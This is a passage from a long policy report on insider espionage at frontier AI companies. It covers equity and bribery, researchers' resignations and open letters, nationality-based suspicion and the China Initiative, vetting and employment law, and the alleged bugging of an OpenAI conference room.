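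A millionaire can also feel poor next to a colleague who has $66 million for doing the same work. In an experiment published in 2012, David Card and colleagues told a random group of University of California employees about a website that showed their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those paid more did not become happier. This is evidence of resentment, not of willingness to steal, but it suggests that the listing could leave some new hires less content than before, even if it made them rich.

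Some people want ownership more than pay, as Linwei Ding apparently did. An employee with $10 million can found a small software company but can't buy the chips to train a leading model, so a backer who offers computing power and a founder's stake could still tempt them.

Wealth can also make a bribe harder to notice. Ames paid cash for a house on a government salary, which should have looked odd. US officials treat unexplained wealth as a warning sign when they decide who may hold a security clearance. But an early Anthropic employee could buy a house without raising suspicion, so looking for unexplained wealth may not expose a paid spy at these companies.

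None of this applies to people who join a company to steal from it. Someone who already works for a foreign intelligence service would lose little by forfeiting shares they never expected to keep. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned investors that someone might get a job there under a false identity, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share data. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, so the warning is not evidence that either has happened.

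### Income, debt and crime

Poorer people are convicted of crimes more often than richer people, but giving someone money may not make them more honest. In 2023 David Cesarini and colleagues compared the criminal records of Swedish lottery players who had won different amounts. Larger prizes did not reduce later convictions, and the researchers ruled out an effect even a fifth as large as the usual gap between people on low and high incomes. The study is unusually relevant to a stock-market listing, because lotteries and listings both produce sudden fortunes that depend heavily on luck. However, lottery winners keep their prize whatever they do next, while employees can lose unvested shares. The study doesn't show whether the threat of that loss prevents crime.

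Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Tyson Van Alfen (2021) compared American financial advisers who worked at the same firm and lived in the same area. Advisers whose homes did worse in value were more likely to commit misconduct, and the effect was stronger for those whose careers would suffer less from breaking the rules. These findings support the argument that a loss of wealth can tempt comfortable professionals and that having more to lose restrains them. They may not carry over to espionage, though, because cheating a client is easier to explain away than selling a secret to a foreign state.

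Financial strain is also common among people who defraud their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases for its 2024 report. The offender had been living beyond their means in 39 per cent of cases and was known to have financial difficulties in 27 per cent. The 39 per cent figure is more troubling for AI companies, because people can outspend even a high income. Neither figure shows how much the risk rises, because the association did not count how many honest employees had the same problems.

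Most white-collar offenders do not start out poor. David Weisburd and colleagues, in *Crimes of the Middle Classes* (1991), examined more than a thousand people convicted in US federal courts and found that many had led ordinary middle-class lives. Some seemed less interested in getting richer than in keeping what they had. An engineer who borrowed money to buy an expensive house could similarly fear losing it if their company's share price fell.

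There is less evidence about spies. Ames, John Walker and Thomas Cavanagh all had money trouble when they offered secrets, but the collections of American cases record motives and payments without comparing spies' debts with those of their colleagues.

### What nobody has measured

There seems to be no published study of whether employees with more equity steal less from technology companies. In the nearest research, on silence about wrongdoing, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies that misreported their accounts were less likely to face a whistleblower if they had granted ordinary employees more stock options. Equity may therefore make staff protect the share price, but that may not protect secrets. An employee who suspects a colleague of spying could report it to prevent a disaster, or keep quiet to avoid a scandal.

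Individual cases can't show whether wealth protects staff from bribery either. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li took its files around the time he sold about $7 million of shares. If that is true, the money did not stop him, but nobody knows how many equally rich colleagues would have taken files if they had been poorer.

Equity probably makes a plain cash bribe a poor way to approach long-serving employees who still have a lot to vest, because their price would be high and they can earn large sums lawfully. It is much less reassuring about contractors, people with hidden debts, or staff who have cashed out and want something new. Controls on copying are still needed, because the risk of losing even a large fortune does little to deter employees who think nobody is watching.

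AI companies could test whether wealth protects staff from bribery better than outside researchers can. Two engineers of the same grade may differ greatly in wealth only because one joined a year earlier, so a company could compare how often wealthier and less wealthy engineers of the same grade break the rules on copying confidential files. Theft for a foreign state is too rare to compare this way, and careless copying is an imperfect substitute for it. The company would also have to account for differences in experience and access between earlier and later hires. Even so, a comparison across several companies would be better evidence than the assumption that wealthy people can't be bribed.

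## Whether strong belief leads to spying or to open protest

The risk of losing a fortune deters only people who care about keeping it, and some AI researchers have put large sums at risk for their beliefs. Some people find this reassuring because those researchers resigned or protested in public, and none is known to have helped a foreign government. They conclude that an employee who can object openly has little reason to spy. Others worry that if belief can outweigh money, owning company shares won't stop a believer from spying, and that an employee with no lawful way to object may break the law.

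In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. A spy does neither, because spying requires staying and seeming content. Hirschman thought complaints were more effective when the people making them could credibly threaten to leave. This should help AI researchers, since rival companies are eager to hire them.

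### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. According to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account Altman agreed, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and told his team that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly.

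OpenAI's standard exit papers required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it had never taken back vested shares and would drop the clause. He may have lost nothing, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

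He then spoke publicly about how OpenAI and its partner Microsoft handled safety. For example, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Neither account included information that would help a competitor build such a model.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). It asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. The signatories accepted that once this channel existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to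 tell the public directly, though they accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested they might need to stop improving their models for a time.

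Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Anthropic listed on the stock market about ten weeks after he left. He has not said how much equity he gave up, and he still holds shares in OpenAI, so his sacrifice is harder to measure than Kokotajlo's. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to win would do later.

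*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet. In 2024, OpenAI staff had made milder criticisms anonymously. Hubinger's openness doesn't prove that junior colleagues feel as free to speak, but it makes open dissent look less dangerous.

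Coxon knew things that a foreign intelligence service would want, held strong beliefs, and had little vested Anthropic stock to lose. He left as publicly as he could. NDTV reported that he later warned about Chinese spies at both companies, which suggests that his fear of AI made him more concerned about theft.

### A protest that the chief executive signed

Two months earlier, employees of the leading AI companies had published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy from 29 July lists 1,171 signatories, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives a slightly later count of 1,224. The signatories feared that automated AI research could advance faster than anyone could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing it down, but did not ask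 for an immediate slowdown.

Signing carried very little risk for them. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and that both companies welcomed the idea. The statement is therefore poor evidence about what employees do when their managers disagree with them. It does, however, make fear of AI an ordinary opinion inside these companies. Unlike Theodore Hall, a worried AI engineer can find hundreds of colleagues who share the worry.

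### Protests over military work

Objections to military work have put staff in more direct conflict with their employers. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, because they believed Google should not help to wage war. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025.

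Later protesters fared worse. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, but some denied taking part. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

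Changing employer may no longer satisfy such people. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies in May, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic was not among them and was in dispute with the department over limits on military use of its Claude models, though it was not refusing all military work. An engineer who wants nothing to do with the military has few leading AI companies left to join, and may have to leave frontier AI work.

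### Yao Shunyu and national feeling

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. (Another AI researcher with the same name went from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent.) In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), he attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too, but he did not feel he could stay.

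He does not explain the other 60 per cent, because most of it involves internal Anthropic information. He left partly because of how the company talked about China, but he still kept its secrets when he publicly explained his decision. Ten days after resigning he started at Google DeepMind, which is also American-owned. It is not public what he gave up by leaving, but anyone who left Anthropic in 2025 with unvested options from the previous year missed a very large rise in their value.

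Yao objected to an insult, and he could respond by leaving. Someone who wants their home country to have a particular training method can't achieve that by resigning in protest. Yao's case is a good reason not to treat offence at a company's China policy as a sign of spying, but it is weaker evidence about people who want their country to have such a method.

### Whistleblowing and spying

Exposing a danger rarely requires the technical detail that a foreign intelligence service wants. Whistleblowers also decide what to disclose, while spies increasingly take instructions. A company can answer a public accusation, as Microsoft answered Kokotajlo's, so a whistleblower who is wrong may find out, but nobody can correct a spy who has misunderstood what the employer is doing.

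Secrecy alone does not distinguish spying from protest, because an anonymous source may hide from an employer for years while wanting the information to become public.

The law protects only some of these disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. To be protected when reporting a danger rather than a breach of the act, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, would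 prefer a lower threshold.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The act does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

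Other protections fill some of the gaps. Most state whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, so they help little when the feared danger breaks no law. Connecticut has adopted its own rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Tam's *United States*. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

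Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and tried to get passed quickly in late September 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would cover contractors as well as employees. It would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let foreign entities obtain AI technology.

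That last provision would have been relevant to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. By his account, summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about the company's poor security and later shared it with the board after a serious incident. OpenAI reprimanded him, then dismissed him for leaking a document that he says contained nothing confidential. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

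Sayidali and colleagues describe another disputed case. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right in either case. But employees who believe that OpenAI punished these people for objecting may keep quiet themselves, even if that belief is wrong.

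### How far open protest prevents spying

Kokotajlo's refusal is strong evidence that belief can outweigh money, but much weaker evidence that someone like him would spy. He was willing to lose $1.7 million to stay free to speak, and spying would have required years of silence. A spy must also deceive friends and risk prison, and someone willing to give up that much money may be unwilling to do either.

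The public cases are a biased sample, though, because everyone can see a resignation on X, while a believer who chose to spy would try to stay hidden.

Open protest has also failed to prevent spying in the past. As a graduate student in the 1980s, Ana Montes openly criticised American policy in Central America. A fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence, and she spied from inside the US Defense Intelligence Agency for about sixteen years and took almost no payment beyond expenses. She was free to campaign against the policy but did not find that enough. Once she was spying, she had to hide her dissent from her colleagues.

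Her case suggests that speaking out is a better outlet for some beliefs than for others. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless wants the public or the government to act, and speaking out can lead to that, but someone who wants a foreign country to win gets little from criticising an employer. Open channels for raising concerns should therefore do more to prevent espionage by people who fear AI than by people loyal to a rival state.

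### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that blocked protest leads to spying would be a person who objected internally, got nowhere, and then secretly gave material to a foreign government. Investigators would need emails or witnesses from before the arrest to show that the objections came first. No such case at an AI company is public.

In some cases, frustration seems to have led people to go public instead. Unnamed people described OpenAI's security lapses to journalists after staff had complained internally, though these may not have been the same people. After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published a long series of essays that argued, among other things, for much tighter security at AI companies. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, said he had raised concerns with colleagues before he gave secret files to journalists in 2013, though the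 agency disputes this. He has lived in Russia since, but nobody has publicly proved that he spied for it.

If open channels prevent covert disclosure, then covert disclosure should also become rarer at companies that introduce trusted ways to object, compared with similar companies that do not. Researchers could test this by comparing anonymous press leaks before and after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, or by comparing staff covered by SB 53 with staff who are not. However, press leaks are a poor measure of espionage, and growing public interest in AI would increase them regardless of these changes.

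A government takeover of the leading projects would make open protest riskier, because officials could classify the research, which would make it a crime to describe much of it to a newspaper. Some of the engineers who now write open letters would probably accept the rules, and others would refuse to join. Those who stayed and still believed the work was reckless would need an inspector or a court with access to the secrets and the power to stop the work. Without one, a foreign recruiter could give them a much better argument for spying than anyone can offer Coxon or Kokotajlo today.

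## Whether nationality predicts risk, and what suspicion does to staff

Employers usually know an engineer's nationality, but not what the engineer believes or fears. Some people in Washington think AI companies should act on nationality, because a few governments badly want American AI and have unusual power over their citizens abroad. Others reply that nationality reveals almost nothing about a particular person, and that suspicion drives away people the companies need.

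### The case for counting nationality

People who treat nationality as a risk factor argue that China's government has more ways to influence Chinese engineers than others. They needn't think those engineers are less honest. Officials can visit an engineer's parents in Chengdu, offer a well-funded post in China and claim that the law requires the engineer to help. An engineer from Ohio with no ties to China is much harder to reach. Supporters can also cite court records, since most federal prosecutions over stolen AI technology have involved someone with a tie to China. In a case before Linwei Ding's, Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who was about to join a Chinese electric-car company, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing a trade secret from Apple's self-driving project.

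In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from working in the national laboratories. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that about 3,200 Chinese citizens were approved to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that vetting can't solve the problem, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and the government intimidates people overseas. They also doubted that officials could vet so many people while China hides their links to the Communist Party. Two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, have since introduced a bill to limit access, according to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026).

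The senators' point about intimidation is serious, because a background check describes a person's past and can't predict how they will respond to a threat next year. But nationality is only a rough guide to who could face such a threat. A naturalised American with a mother in Wuhan may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Vancouver. Russia pressured Hector Cabrera Fuentes, a Mexican, through his wife and her daughters.

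The court record is weaker evidence than it looks. By one count, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China, so Chinese researchers would appear in many cases even if they were no likelier than anyone else to steal. Investigators may also scrutinise them more closely. In a 2018 study of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, the lawyer Andrew Kim found that prosecutors never proved espionage or another serious crime against 21 per cent of defendants with Chinese names, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. Kim inferred ethnicity from names, and defendants who weren't convicted of a serious crime may still have committed one. Still, a gap that large suggests prosecutors charged some people of Chinese descent on weaker evidence.

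### Jacob Coxon's claim

About a month after he resigned, Jacob Coxon told the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on his podcast that he was 90 per cent sure China had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons, which were thin. He said people inside the companies talk about the spying, sometimes as a joke, though he thought it was serious.

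Coxon named nobody and said he didn't want a witch hunt. When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not think Chen was a spy. He complained that the companies don't run background checks on people building what could be a superweapon, but admitted he was not a security expert. He expected a ban on Chinese citizens at some point and found this a little sad because they were his friends.

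A former Anthropic researcher has warned that China placed spies in two major American AI companies, but 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* points out that he offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, replied on social media that the claim seemed really irresponsible, according to Antena 3. His criticism is fair, because researchers who train models have no special knowledge of counter-intelligence, and a security team that had found a spy would probably tell as few of them as possible. The claim could still be true, since China has an obvious reason to place spies there.

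Even if Coxon is right, his figure gives no reason to suspect any particular colleague. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that the company has at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 per cent, but each employee is still 99.95 per cent likely to be innocent. Someone who suspects a Chinese colleague because of the 90 per cent figure has confused the chance that the company has a spy with the chance that a particular employee is one.

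### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage linked to China, including the theft of trade secrets. It ended the programme in February 2022, after critics said it unfairly targeted Chinese and Asian American researchers.

The initiative did catch people who stole secrets or worked for Chinese intelligence, including Xiaorong You, the chemist who stole coating formulas, and Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu invited American aviation experts to lecture in China in order to get their employers' technology. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

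But many of the cases had little to do with spying. In late 2021 MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with nearly 150 defendants, almost 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers economic espionage and trade-secret theft, because prosecutors had increasingly turned to academics who failed to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant forms. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, but that figure is less informative because it partly reflects cases that were still open and defendants who were abroad.

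Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been an American citizen for two decades when federal agents arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese affiliations in a grant application to the Department of Energy. When they announced the charges, they also mentioned a large sum from a Chinese university, but MIT said the money was for the institute and not for Chen himself. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after energy officials told them that the department had not required him to disclose the affiliations.

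Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught at the University of Tennessee. In 2020 prosecutors charged him with hiding a part-time post in Beijing from NASA, which the law bars from funding joint work with China. At his trial an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. Agents had followed Hu and his son for nearly two years and tried to persuade Hu to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him because the evidence did not show that he had meant to cheat NASA. The university had already dismissed him but later gave him his job back.

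When the department ended the initiative, Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign of racial bias in its decisions. He accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had made people think the department applied a different standard to those with ties to China. Chen and Hu would probably find this distinction between bias and the appearance of bias unhelpful, since each lost a year or more of his career before the case against him failed.

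Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned in practice, though not in name. Robert Fisher, who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that investigations of researchers with links to China had risen sharply, though most had not led to charges (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Fisher hears from people under investigation, so he is well placed to notice an increase but not to judge how many of the cases are justified. Another lawyer, Clay Zhu, sees a shift from criminal charges to civil enforcement, which attracts less attention (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Lawmakers removed language aimed at reviving the initiative from a spending bill after 82 civil rights organisations opposed it.

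### What scientists of Chinese descent reported

The best-known evidence of how the initiative affected researchers is *Caught in the Crossfire*, by Yu Xie and colleagues, published in its final version in *PNAS* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with permanent or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 per cent of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

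People who were frightened or angry may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower. People who think about leaving also may not leave, and most of the Chinese-educated AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed. A Stanford analysis found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75 per cent after 2018, but the pandemic and better-funded posts in China also encouraged people to go.

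The survey is more convincing about behaviour that takes little effort. A scientist can stop applying for grants or drop a Chinese collaborator without moving house. At an AI company, the equivalent might be not reporting a strange message from a recruiter. An engineer who has read about Hu may think that reporting it will get the engineer investigated, not the recruiter. Companies learn about approaches mainly from their staff, so if Chinese-born staff stop reporting them, companies will not hear from the people most likely to be approached by China.

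Suspicion could also make it easier for a foreign service to persuade a researcher to come home, or to help from abroad, because the service can argue that Americans will never trust them. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly over how it talked about China, but he joined another American company. Someone who expected the same treatment everywhere in the United States would have less reason to stay in the country.

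### Qian Xuesen

Critics of such suspicion most often cite the case of Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States from China in 1935, studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found what became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he worked on rockets for the American military, and in 1945 he went to Germany with a team that questioned its rocket scientists. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

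In June 1950 the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and the government withdrew his security clearance. He decided to go back to China. Customs officers then seized his luggage, claiming it held secret papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, because he knew too much. He spent five years under restrictions in Los Angeles until the United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China over captured Americans. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In 1956 China put him in charge of its new missile research institute, and he became known as the father of its missile and space programmes.

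Qian had been building a career and a family in California, so the accusation probably caused him to leave when he did. But he might not have stayed for good otherwise. His father was ailing in China, the new government wanted its scientists back, and Chinese accounts say that he had always meant to return. China would have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and engineers in the late 1950s, but it would probably have taken longer.

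Qian's case is good evidence that a country can lose a brilliant scientist through suspicion, but not that suspicion turns people into spies, because nobody showed that he spied before or after the accusation. He is also only one man, remembered because he turned out to matter so much. Most scientists who lost their clearances in those years did not go on to build weapons for a rival.

### Five spies among 5,000 employees

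The arithmetic that makes it so hard to pick out spies among holders of security clearances also applies inside one company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a company's 5,000 employees are spies. The company uses a screen that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

- It catches 0.80 × 5 = 4 spies and misses one.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 4,995 people, or about 250.
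- Of the 254 people it flags, only 4 are spies, or about 1.6 per cent.

The screen is useful in that a flagged employee is 16 times as likely to be a spy as an employee picked at random. Whether the company should use it depends on what the company does with a flag. If each flag leads to a short, private review of which files the person has copied, finding four spies may justify 250 reviews. But if the company dismisses everyone who is flagged, about 62 innocent employees lose their jobs for every spy.

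Screening by nationality would do worse. Imagine that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees come from one country and that four of the five spies are among them. Employees from that country are then 16 times as likely to be spies as the rest (1 in 250 compared with 1 in 4,000), so nationality does predict risk. But 996 of the 1,000 are innocent, and a company that excluded all 1,000 would lose a fifth of its staff and still employ a spy. The foreign intelligence service could also start recruiting people of other nationalities, as China's did when it paid Americans to spy.

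Other governments want the same secrets. Russia and American allies such as France and Israel also spy in Silicon Valley, according to *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026). Key4biz adds the Gulf states and rival companies to the list. A company that watched only its Chinese staff would be poorly prepared for spying by any of them.

### Government help with vetting

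Coxon's complaint about background checks is broadly fair if he means the investigations people undergo before handling government secrets. Commercial checks typically cover identity, education and criminal record. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants over fears of Chinese espionage, but a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant.

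President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, gave the defence and energy secretaries and two intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together and assisting with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't mention the nationality of company staff or say what vetting would involve. An analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, stresses that taking part is voluntary.

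The government has not set up a counter-intelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum computing, Defense One reports. It has also closed the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024, according to Key4biz. The White House answered critics by citing a 42 per cent rise in counter-intelligence arrests in 2025, but arrests are a poor measure of whether companies are getting better advice about whom to trust.

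In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue for vetting people according to risk, so that American companies can keep hiring the best researchers from abroad. Government security clearances offer a partial model. Investigators consider where an applicant's close relatives live, what kind of government that country has, and whether the applicant has hidden foreign contacts. The applicant can respond. Normally only citizens can get a clearance, but many with family abroad do.

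Vetting researchers well takes trained people. The Pentagon turned to an AI tool to vet the China ties of professors it funds after a watchdog criticised the department for having too few trained staff (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). Experts warned that the tool could misunderstand research partnerships, and that its mistakes might hide real espionage unless humans made the final decision.

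### What employment law allows

American companies generally can't legally refuse to hire people because they are from China. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by national origin, which includes ancestry. Immigration law also forbids them to turn away refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens. Exceptions apply where a law, an executive order or a government contract restricts who may do a job. A voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 probably wouldn't create such an exception.

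Coxon pointed to SpaceX as an example of stricter hiring. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before it shares certain technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, but they treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025. Ding was a permanent resident, so rules like these would not by themselves have kept him out of Google.

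### Screening, access and support

| Measure | Whom it might stop | Whom it would miss | Effect on innocent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding people by nationality | Some people whom that country's government sends or pressures | Citizens who volunteer, and anyone working for another country | All those excluded lose a job |
| Vetting each person's ties and conduct | People hiding a second job or a foreign contract | People who decide to spy after the check | Intrusive questions and some unfair refusals |
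| Limiting and recording who copies files | Anyone who needs to copy files, whatever their reason | People who pass on what they remember | Slower work for everyone |
| Helping staff under pressure | People who want to refuse | People who want to spy | Little or none |

The Ding case is a good test of these measures. A screen for Chinese origin would have flagged him along with thousands of his Google colleagues, giving investigators no reason to start with him. Closer checks on outside work might have revealed that he was an executive of a Beijing start-up while working for Google. An alarm on uploads to personal accounts could have caught him in May 2022, before he had taken most of the files, and would have worked equally well on an employee of any nationality.

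An alarm can't stop an employee from passing on what they remember, so support for staff under pressure still matters. A company can offer that support sooner if it knows which employees have relatives within reach of a hostile government, but employees won't volunteer this information if they expect to be taken off a project because of it.

A company can ease that worry by basing the checks on a person's job instead of nationality. Everyone who can copy model weights, including American-born executives, would answer the same questions about debts, outside work and foreign contacts. The checks would still affect staff from some countries more, because they would have more to declare, but an engineer from Chengdu would at least know that her manager had answered the same questions.

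## The OpenAI recording-device case

Abdulrahman Alfozan would have had a lot to declare in such a check. He is a Saudi citizen and a US permanent resident. His lawyers say he made 20 trips between the two countries in five years, and a member of the Saudi royal family wanted to hire him. None of that is a crime. In October 2026 federal agents arrested him on suspicion of bugging a conference room at OpenAI, where he worked as an engineer. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided whether he did it.

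### The device and the charge

Alfozan, 35, has degrees from MIT and Berkeley and joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says the company concluded that someone had installed it around 28 September. Office cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. OpenAI told the FBI that it had identified a suspect, according to the Hindustan Times. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

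Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. FBI Director Kash Patel said the device was allegedly there to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people who try to steal American technology. But the charge is much narrower. Alfozan faces one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove it without showing that anyone discussed a trade secret or that he intended to give the recordings to anyone else.

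### What investigators say they found

CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports the early evidence that prosecutors described in a memorandum on 18 October. Alfozan's phone allegedly held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. He had allegedly searched for information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, and his notes suggested that he planned to collect the devices before leaving the company. UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* adds that OpenAI found another device in a bag he had left in a printer room.

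In November prosecutors said that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he appeared to have sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject, and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He also seemed to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of a document marked "confidential", apparently the proposed terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

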